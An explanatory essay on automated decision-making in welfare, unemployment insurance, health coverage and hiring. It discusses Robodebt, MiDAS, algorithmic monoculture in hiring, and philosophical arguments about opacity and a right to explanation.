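Centrelink had long compared its records with the tax office's. Before Robodebt, its staff followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. At its height, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

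The letters did not tell people that the debt was based on an average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that early versions asked people to check an annual income figure online and left out the telephone number of the team that handled the scheme. Someone like Dan would naturally confirm the A$26,000 on his screen because it was correct, but doing so would allow the software to average it. A claimant who had moved house might never see the letter, and some people first heard of their debt from a private collection agency.

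To object, a claimant had to show what she had earned in each fortnight, sometimes five or more years earlier. She needed payslips or bank statements, even if her old employer had closed. The government could demand those records from employers and had done so before, but now it left her to find them. If she sent nothing, the government relied on the average.

She could also ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, as some claimants did. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. An appeal might have led a higher body to decide the question for everyone. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and other claimants had no way to learn of it because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued for more than two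 years after the rulings.

Journalists and an online campaign had made the false debts widely known by early 2017, but the scheme continued until Deanna Amato brought a case that ended it, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government had claimed about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund towards it. After she sued, officials obtained her actual pay records and found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring that the demand had no proper basis. A few days earlier it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

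A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then examined how the scheme had lasted so long. In the July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during its 2017 investigation. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices were among the witnesses.

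In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. The settlement that Justice Murphy approved in 2021 added A$112 million, which was roughly interest on the money the government had wrongly taken. The claimants' lawyers later reopened the case using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

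### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. When the two differed, it could flag the difference as possible fraud and send the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could determine that she had committed fraud. Until August 2015, the agency let it make many of these determinations with no employee involved.

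A federal appeals court described the process in 2019 in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a suit by claimants against officials and the companies that had built the system. The claimants also complained of "income spreading". They said MiDAS divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who lost her job halfway through appeared to have been working while she drew benefits. Dan had the same problem, but over a longer period.

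An accusation of fraud is far more serious than a claim that someone was overpaid by mistake, because fraud requires intent. In Michigan, it could also bring a penalty of four times the overpayment. A claimant overpaid by US$1,000 might owe US$5,000, plus interest at 12 percent. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The 93 percent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases in which the software alone had found fraud. The agency concluded that 20,965 of them involved no fraud. It later extended the review to 40,195 such cases, and the share of wrong findings fell to 85 percent. In another 22,589 cases an employee had taken some part in the decision, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. These rates apply to fraud findings, not to all the claims that MiDAS processed, most of which never led to an accusation. Some of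 the people in these cases had also been overpaid through an honest mistake. Even so, the figures imply that the agency wrongly accused about 44,000 people of fraud in less than two years.

The lower rate where an employee took part suggests that even limited human involvement helped. How much it helped is unclear, because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff. Wrongly calling people frauds 44 percent of the time is still scandalous, even though it is lower than 85 percent.

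The questionnaire did not tell claimants why the agency suspected them. The agency sent many notices to addresses where people no longer lived, or to accounts on its website that they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, but many learned there was a decision to appeal only when money was missing from their pay or tax refund.

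Lawyers for unemployed workers noticed the pattern when clients kept coming to them with similar stories. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers, a trade union, sued in federal court, and that August the agency stopped letting the software find fraud on its own. After its review, the agency refunded about US$21 million. Some claimants had also lost homes or gone bankrupt, and a refund did not undo that harm.

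In a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sought compensation for the seizures themselves. The state argued that they could not sue it for money over a breach of their constitutional right to a fair process. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

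### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. Since January 2026, its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) has introduced such checks in six states for a short list of services, including certain skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and some knee operations. Technology companies carry out the checks with the help of AI. A doctor who does not ask beforehand faces a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. The agency says that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request. Doctors may also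 resubmit refused requests. These are real safeguards that Dan did not have. But the company that employs the clinician earns more when Medicare spends less, and a clinician who gets a few minutes per case may find it easiest to agree with the software. How many refusals clinicians overturn and how long patients wait will be better measures of WISeR than how much it saves.

### What did the harm?

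People could not understand these decisions because the organisations had not told them what the rules were. Technical complexity had little to do with it. The sum that produced Dan's debt could be done by hand, and anyone who knew that he had worked for half the year could see the mistake. MiDAS relied largely on rules that its designers had written, and Uber acted against drivers because of their ratings or signs of suspected fraud. Some of the software behind the fraud checks may have been complicated, but the regulator's findings don't depend on that. Most of Robodebt's victims would have seen at once why the debt was false if they had received a letter with the sentence "we have assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight".

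The reversed burden of proof seems to have mattered most. A mismatch between two sets of records is a good reason to look into a case. Governments are entitled to recover overpayments, and some of the people Robodebt pursued had been overpaid. If Centrelink had used the same software and the same averages, but had required an officer to get the payslips before sending a demand, Dan would probably never have heard from it. The average became harmful when the government treated it as proof of a debt unless the claimant could show otherwise, and the claimant was usually the party least able to find the records. In Michigan, the agency went further and treated silence as evidence of dishonesty.

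Checking payslips takes staff time, so the number of officers had limited how many people Centrelink could pursue. By making claimants do the checking, the government removed that limit and could send out as many letters in a week as it previously had in a year. An officer who used averages carelessly by hand could have wronged the people on her own list, and a colleague or supervisor might have stopped her, but the automated system reached 433,000 people.

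Australia and Michigan both had independent bodies that could cancel a debt, and Carney cancelled several, but claimants had nobody who could stop the practice. To appeal, a person also has to know about the decision, find the evidence in time and think a debt of A$2,000 is worth the trouble. When most people don't appeal, an agency loses little by giving way to the few who do, and it can keep sending letters to everyone else. If the authority is right, Uber's drivers had less recourse, because only people who worked for Uber could restore an account it had closed.

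Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong about the facts on an enormous scale, which makes them difficult to use as evidence for the argument from freedom. A critic can say that nobody would have had anything to object to if the data had been accurate. The false debts did take away people's freedom to use their own money, as when the government kept Amato's tax refund, but any false debt would do that, and better arithmetic would have prevented these.

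Uber's case is a better test of whether an accurate result is enough, although it is smaller and still before the courts. The Dutch authority objected that Uber had ended drivers' income without a person considering the case and without telling them enough to contest the decision. It did not have to find that the drivers were innocent of fraud or that passengers had rated them unfairly. Some may have been bad drivers, and as Mills & Reeve remark, people in any job expect poor performance to have consequences. If Uber's process was wrong even where the rating was deserved, the drivers had a claim to something besides an accurate result. Robodebt and MiDAS offer little to persuade a reader who thinks that a deserved deactivation wrongs nobody, however it comes about.

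## What changes when one system decides for very many people?

A driver who thinks Uber has wrongly closed his account can apply to another company. If that company buys its screening software from the same supplier, it may reject him for the same reason, and so may the next company he tries. This is called systemic exclusion, where many institutions reject the same person because they use the same or similar systems. Each company may be doing nothing worse than an employer that uses a poor test, so any further wrong must come from the repetition.

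In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Creel and the law professor Hellman argue that the repetition is what matters. They concede that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody.

### Why one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces, and an applicant complains that this is arbitrary. She might mean that she could not have predicted it. Creel and Hellman think she may have a right to predictability if the manager advertised other criteria and she relied on them. But then her complaint is that the manager misled her, and they doubt that being misled always gives her a claim.

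She might instead mean that the manager followed no rule. That complaint hardly fits software, which always follows some rule. If she objects that nobody could understand the rule, they answer that explanations matter for other reasons, such as exposing racial discrimination or letting people correct false data.

She most plausibly means that the decision was unreasonable. A lender might have a duty to refuse loans only for reasons that serve the public or the borrower, but breaking that duty would be wrong whether or not the refusal was arbitrary. The remaining possibility is that an arbitrary decision fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. One mistake does not prove this, since every test produces some. The applicant has to show that another test would have worked better overall, given the evidence available. She can easily show this about a test based on shoelaces. But then her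 complaint is that the manager owed it to her to pursue his own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why he would owe her that.

Creel and Hellman make exceptions for promises, for criminal justice, and for bad reasons such as race, which can wrong an applicant even when they serve the employer's aims. Apart from these exceptions, their concession seems right, and it fits the idea of an override. Marta's bank cancelled a payment she was entitled to make with her own money, whereas an employer who rejects applicants only declines to give them something they asked for.

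### When every employer makes the same mistake

A program trained on past cases can learn patterns that hold only in its training data. One image classifier distinguished wolves from dogs largely by detecting snow, because photographers often take pictures of wolves in winter. A program for diagnosing pneumonia relied on the word "PORTABLE", which a mobile scanner stamped on images of patients who came by ambulance. A hiring program could learn to reject graduates of one college because the few in its data happened to be bad employees.

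Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1 in 10 million. If they share one screening tool that always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 5. The expected number of wrongful rejections is two in both cases. For 10,000 such applicants, the results would be roughly these:

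| | Ten independent judgements | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly rejected by nobody | 1,074 | 8,000 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by some employers | 8,926 | 0 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total wrongful rejections | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Most of these people do better with the shared tool, because it makes all its mistakes about the other 2,000. No employer would notice the difference from its own records, which would show a 20 percent error rate either way.

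Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that requires a justification. They point to several moral theories that would support this, including the view that an autonomous person needs enough opportunities to choose among, but they don't defend any one theory. The harm is more serious when more institutions use the same tool and when the opportunity matters more. Excluding people with an arbitrary tool has no justification, since the tool doesn't even serve the employers well. An accurate tool does serve them, but that may not be enough to justify excluding someone from nearly a whole sector.

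*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) distinguishes growth that only produces more of the same harm from growth that produces a new kind of effect. Robodebt was mostly the first kind, since it sent false debts to more people. Delivery robots could be an example of the second. A few on a pavement are a nuisance, but enough of them could change the character of a neighbourhood where people walk. Growth can also affect different people, show that a harm once thought trivial is serious, or make a familiar remedy useless. The ten employers fit this account well, because the total number of mistakes is the same in both columns, but in one of them 2,000 people have nowhere left to apply. The usual remedy also fails, because an applicant who persuades one employer to reconsider still faces the same tool at the other nine.

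Standard measures of fairness compare groups, so they can miss this. If half of the 10,000 applicants are women and the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it treats the sexes equally at every employer, but all ten employers still turn away the same 2,000 people.

### Choosing at random

Creel and Hellman want governments to stop any one company's tools from dominating a sector, but they doubt that this would be enough. Good data are expensive, so rival companies often train their programs on the same data. American developers of medical programs, for instance, have relied disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York, so programs from different companies may fail the same patients elsewhere.

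They propose introducing randomness. Several models can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are the best qualified. One model selects nine of the ten but misses Juan, while another selects nine but misses Alice. An employer has no reason to prefer either model. If the software picks one of the models at random for each decision, neither Alice nor Juan loses every opportunity, and employers lose little or nothing. Computer scientists call such a set of models a random classifier ensemble.

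How much this helps depends on how much the models disagree. Suppose there are five. An applicant whom only one model rejects has a 0.2 chance of rejection at each employer, which brings her chance of ten rejections back to about 1 in 10 million. If four of the five reject her, that chance is about 11 percent, and if all five do, the random choice makes no difference. The software must also choose a model separately for each employer, because if it chose only once, an unlucky draw would get her rejected by all ten.

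Randomness makes it less likely that all of an applicant's job applications will fail for the same bad reason. It may seem to conflict with the foresight condition, because she cannot know which model will be used to assess her, but someone planning a job search probably cares more about this protection than about predicting any single answer.

### Evidence from hiring

When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it in 2021, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the result. Two firms each hire one person, using either their own method or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under some conditions, each firm does best by choosing the shared algorithm, but together they hire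 weaker candidates than if both had used their own methods, because two independent judgements contain more information than one. The loss is modest, and it concerns the quality of the people hired, not the freedom of those rejected.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and four co-authors, including Creel, warned that shared algorithms could exclude the same individuals everywhere. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found inputs that every system they compared got wrong.

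The best evidence about real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company whose online games are meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the role, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

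Ten percent of people who applied for four positions, and 4 percent of those who applied for ten, received no recommendation for any of them. The software rejected about 42 percent of applications on average. As a rough check, independent decisions at that rate would leave about 3 percent of people rejected for all four positions, and far fewer than 1 in 1,000 rejected for all ten. The researchers' comparison, which allowed for differences between positions, also showed more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would explain.

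Different employers rarely used an identical model on the same person. Most of the repetition came from different models that used the same game results, so giving each employer its own model did not make the decisions independent.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead employers to agree about real people. Bommasani and colleagues accept that they had no measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were. Some of those whom the software rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates whom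 any careful employer might have turned down.

The researchers also tested whether applying more widely would have helped, by running 939 people through 495 of the models. Every person got at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by all the models. But people do not apply for every job. When they limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 1 in 1,000. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. Even a recommendation only meant that a recruiter might look at the application.

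Employers can now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, to rank CVs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues simulated firms that do this for the same job description, each interviewing a quarter of the applicants. If ten firms chose at random, about 6 percent of people would get no interview. If all ten had identical lists, 75 percent would get none. Compared with a random mix of models, exclusion rose somewhat when firms used models from one company or all used the newest models, but these increases were fairly small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model. These results give more support to breaking up a dominant supplier than Creel and Hellman expected, although the simulation ignored how well people suited the job and that nobody can accept more than one job.

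### Does a shared system leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion rests on a mistake. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one, however employers choose. A shared ranking does not keep the runner-up from being hired either, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list. The calculation with ten employers counts rejections but does not account for who fills the jobs.

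It would be worse if the same ten people lost out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person behind. For example, if one firm ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cal third, and another ranks them in the opposite order, Ann and Cal get the two jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ann and Cal get the jobs again and Ben is still without one.

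This reply is strong for jobs but weaker where the supply is not fixed. A bank can open one account without closing another. If the five banks that share a fraud detector all refuse Marta, nobody else gets an account in her place, and more people go without one.

The reply also covers how many people miss out but not what they can do about it. Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a shared system stops people from learning from a rejection and doing better next time. They think it applies to a caricature in which the algorithm uses only traits people cannot change, and they add that having many separate systems tends to favour people who have the means to send more applications. But pymetrics came close to the caricature. It let people take its games only once every 330 days and reused the results, so someone who played badly could do little about it for most of a year.

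### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday, a supplier of personnel software. Every company rejected him (Montgomery, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application (Financial Express, *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*). In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools disadvantage people because of race, age and disability. Three other applicants later joined him as named plaintiffs.

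On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains her reasons. The plaintiffs may use California's discrimination law because they allege that Workday runs its screening from its headquarters there. One of them, Jill Hughes, may argue that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as evidence of poor health. Judge Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. In July a federal judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a separate ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

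All of this concerns whether the claims may go forward. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that they caused Mobley's rejections. Workday calls the claims false. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says the tools do not make hiring decisions, customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", and the software considers only qualifications.

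Counting rejections cannot settle the dispute. Someone with a 2 percent chance of an interview each time he applies has a 13 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row through bad luck. At 24 percent, about the rate at which companies responded to the economists' invented applicants, 100 failures in a row would be practically impossible without a common cause. That cause might be Workday's software, but it might also be a gap in his CV that recruiters everywhere dislike.

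Workday's reply also affects whether there is a monoculture. If recruiters often interview people the software rates poorly, 100 employers have made something like 100 separate judgements. Montgomery doubts that recruiters are so independent, because they see the software's recommendation without the reasoning behind it, and people tend to defer to automated results. Records of how often employers departed from the recommendations would be better evidence than either side's description.

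Even if Mobley wins, the law will not protect everyone Creel and Hellman are concerned about. His case depends on showing discrimination by race, age or disability. An applicant generally has no such claim if every employer rejects her because the software misreads the layout of her CV, though she may be shut out just as completely.

### One system in place of a thousand prejudices

Leaving these decisions to people has obvious faults too. A standard system could replace the private prejudices of thousands of managers, and its maker could correct a fault for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect in the results of one algorithm than in many employers' separate choices.

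Whether people gain from this exchange depends on whether managers share the same prejudices. One manager's taste for purple shoelaces does little lasting harm, because the next manager won't share it. When managers' mistakes are unrelated in this way, they are spread among many people, and a shared tool would concentrate errors on a few. But managers do share many prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that managers underrate people with non-native accents. All ten employers may already underrate an applicant with such an accent, and a single tool that really ignored accents would give her opportunities she has never had.

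Someone also has to find a fault before it can be corrected. Researchers from pymetrics pooled all of the company's applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as those guidelines require, and found such a gap for Black applicants in about 11 percent of the positions they could test. They could do this because pymetrics had given them its records, but Mobley's lawyers have had less access. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data. The judge ruled that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had prepared it.

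Even complete records don't reveal some faults. An employer finds out if it hires a bad worker, but it never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared the same records, they failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept their own, because an unlucky start could lead everyone to avoid it. Similarly, employers that decide separately sometimes hire the kind of person others have stopped hiring, and discover that she is good at the job.

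Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one by averaging their scores. In their simulations, employers using the average hired slightly better people than employers who each used their own algorithm. Averaging would reduce the number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would still affect the same people everywhere, which the random choice of models is meant to prevent.

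The case for one standard system is therefore good when the system replaces a prejudice that managers widely share, when outsiders can test it job by job, and when employers try out some of the people it would reject. The company that sells the system also needs a reason to fix it, and may not have one if the employers who buy it are satisfied and the people it fails are not customers. Fixing the system would help only with future applications. A corrected model would recommend Alice the next time she applied, but the jobs she missed would have gone to other people, and she might have stopped applying.

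## What does a person lose when a decision cannot be explained?

If employers' software keeps rejecting Alice and nobody tells her why, she has to guess what to do next. She could take another course, rewrite her CV or look for a different kind of work, and she might waste months on any of these. She would have this problem even if the software had assessed her correctly, and several philosophers think that leaving her to guess is itself a wrong.

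### Why people cannot find out

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. The people affected may lack the training to understand those workings, even if they have the code. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand, because machine learning produces a huge number of numerical weights that need not match any reason a person would give.

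An organisation can end its own secrecy at any time. CoreLogic, the company behind CrimSAFE, could have printed Mikhail Arroyo's supposed offence on his report. Most people will never learn to read code, but an organisation can describe its rules in plain words or pay an expert to explain them.

Complexity is harder to remove. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems opaque in practice from those opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if an expert could follow each part but there are too many parts to get through, or if the company retrains the model before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for instance because its inner layers do not correspond to anything people can identify. Wood and Rebera think virtually all machine-learning systems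 trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Publishing such a model does not make it simple, but a lender can choose a different one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models people can read, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. Readable models may be less accurate, depending on the task. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that people often overstate the technical obstacle. Even if nobody can trace how a system reached a particular result, a company can disclose what data it used and how often the system makes mistakes.

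### Planning without knowing the rules

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its results. Alice's references are a cause of her rejection if better ones, with the rest of her application unchanged, would have improved her chances. From this definition he builds an argument about autonomy:

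1. People shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a university place.
2. They can prepare effectively only if they know what influences those decisions.
3. An opaque system keeps them from knowing this.
4. Therefore an opaque system that makes life-changing decisions undermines their autonomy.

Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1, which uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. No team of people or other program selects better candidates. Rejected applicants can ask for a decision by other means, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government cannot tell whether to stay in the student union or take an extra maths course. She also cannot weigh her career against having a family, seeing friends or learning the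 sitar, because she doesn't know what the career requires.

GOV-1 is a better example than Robodebt for the argument from freedom, because the student would still have her complaint if GOV-1's results were more accurate. Her complaint is strong partly because GOV-1 controls every government job. If only one employer in a hundred used it, she could prepare for the others.

A person does not need to know everything that affects a decision. Vaassen gives the example of a Twitter handle without numerals, which slightly helps white women with foreign law degrees and makes no difference to anyone else. Nobody could plan their life around such a narrow effect. It is useful to know that almost every successful applicant has a university degree, because that rule holds in most circumstances.

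Some causes of a decision are beyond a person's control. If GOV-1 favoured people who had grown up abroad, learning this would not help the student get the job, but it could save her years of preparing for it. Vaassen's argument is close to the foresight condition, though it concerns how people can influence a decision as well as whether they can predict it. He adds that people are less responsible for missing a goal when they could not have known how to reach it.

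### What people are owed even when they can do nothing

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, start from the similar premise that people need information about the important parts of their lives to govern them. Denying people this information without a good enough reason fails to respect their autonomy. An organisation that uses software to make a serious decision about someone often has such information when that person does not. The person therefore has a claim to it, though stronger considerations can override that claim.

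One basis for this claim is *practical agency*, the ability to act effectively on one's values. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamines. The charge was against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, the company that ran the check, had the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number and could have told the two apart, but its "instant" product did not use that information. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One company's report also included charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

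Once Taylor knows that quick searches confuse her with other people, she can warn the next employer or supply a better report herself. Rubel and colleagues think her claim to this information is especially strong because the report was supposed to describe her own conduct and because the system made errors. They also think she has a claim to have the false data corrected. Knowing about the errors was not enough to stop them from spreading, because ChoicePoint told her that it could not alter the sources of its data, and another company had an explicit policy of not changing records when people reported inaccuracies.

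Another basis is *cognitive agency*, a person's ability to understand her situation and decide what to think of it. By the time Carmen Arroyo learned why the apartment complex had refused her son, it was too late to do anything meaningful about it. Rubel and colleagues argue that she was still entitled to know. They rely on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that even a kind lie wrongs the person who believes it, whether or not it changes what she does, because it keeps her from seeing her life as it is. They think withholding important information can do the same.

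The comparison with lying is imperfect. A liar gives someone a false belief, whereas an organisation that says nothing leaves her ignorant, and people have no general duty to inform one another. The claim needs a further reason why this organisation owes her the information. Rubel and colleagues' reason is that the decision is serious, which is why they don't think Spotify owes its listeners an explanation for every song it recommends.

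A person needs less detail to understand a decision than to challenge it. Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin courts gave Eric Loomis enough to understand his sentence, because the judge had explained his own reasons for it. To challenge the risk score, Loomis would also have needed to know whether COMPAS had used accurate data about him and worked for people like him.

### One loan refusal, three letters

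Suppose Marta applies for a car loan eight months after her bank froze her account. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 580 points. The scoring formula is invented for this example and is much simpler than many real ones.

| | Marta's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 620 |
| Months in current job (1 point each) | 10 | +10 |
| Missed payments in the past year (minus 30 each) | 1 | −30 |
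| Share of income spent on existing debts (minus 2 per percentage point) | 25% | −50 |
| Total | | 550 |

If the lender's letter gives no reason, Marta can apply elsewhere or guess why she was refused. She might decide that her wages are too low and look for a better-paid job. If she changed jobs, she would lose the 10 points she has for staying in her current one.

If the letter lists the three factors that counted, she can check them. She realises that the missed payment was a phone bill her bank failed to pay during the freeze. If she gets the phone company to remove it from her record, her score will rise to exactly 580. But she can't tell from the letter how much each factor matters. If she instead pays off debts until they take 15 percent of her income, her score will reach only 570, and the lender will refuse her again.

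A third letter might say that the lender would have approved the loan if Marta's debts had taken 10 percent of her income. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result, and it gives her a target. Rubel and colleagues point out that such explanations are easy to understand and that companies can produce them cheaply without revealing how the whole system works. But this letter does not mention the missed payment, so Marta might spend her savings on her debts when it would have been enough to correct her record or wait four months, until the missed payment was too old to count.

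Software that produces these explanations usually looks for the smallest change that would have altered the result. Vaassen, drawing on Rudin, objects that what counts as small depends on the person. One applicant might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another neighbourhood, while another might find moving easier. He suggests giving people several realistic options. The best letter for Marta would list the factors, so that she could correct the false one, and give her several targets. The lender would have to keep those targets in place long enough for her to reach one.

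### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district scored its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The program was meant to measure how much each teacher had contributed to her students' progress in standardised tests. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to keep. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the district.

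SAS treated EVAAS as a trade secret, and a teacher could not recalculate her own score. An expert who examined the system for the teachers could not reproduce the scores either. EVAAS used data about all the district's teachers to calculate each score, so a mistake about one teacher could affect the others' scores. The district admitted that it would not correct a faulty score, because doing so would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone's results.

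The teachers had good reason to want to check. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, cite a warning from the American Statistical Association about scores of this kind. Studies typically find that teachers account for 1 to 14 percent of the variation in students' test results, and the scores are so imprecise that teacher rankings are unstable even under the best conditions.

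In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to give a teacher facing dismissal enough detail to show any error in the case against her. Smith reasoned that the Houston teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He did not order SAS to reveal its program. He wrote that if a public employer could not use a secret program fairly, the remedy was to stop the employer from relying on it.

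Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that EVAAS was too unreliable for the district to use at all. In his view, the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Under his ruling, the district could lawfully use a poor measure, but perhaps not one that teachers had no way to verify. The case settled that October without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

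The settlement protected teachers' ability to contest a dismissal but did little to help them plan. Even a teacher who could reproduce her score would learn only that her students had improved less than the program predicted, not what to do differently in the classroom.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

A strong reason to explain decisions is not yet a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation*, an article by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, defends the right. She bases it on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*: people's ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions, to adapt their behaviour to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, lacks all of this. He never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed, so he could not have avoided it and cannot show that he is innocent.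 Vredenburgh's argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution that has power over their lives.
2. Opacity threatens this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

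Private companies can count as unavoidable if they control something people need for a fair chance in life, so the argument could apply to Marta's lender. The lender would have to explain how its rules work and what justifies them. Marta would learn that her debts lowered her score, and why the lender thinks this is a good reason to refuse her. Vredenburgh suggests that experts could provide some of these explanations for free, which would help people who cannot interpret technical information.

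Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation. They reject even a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. The premise that explanations work better than the alternatives seems open to doubt when someone only wants a mistake corrected. An applicant wrongly refused a loan might prefer a new decision tomorrow to an explanation next month, but a new decision will not help her prepare for her next application. Vaassen makes this point about outside auditors, who can support a complaint of bias without giving applicants any information they can act on.

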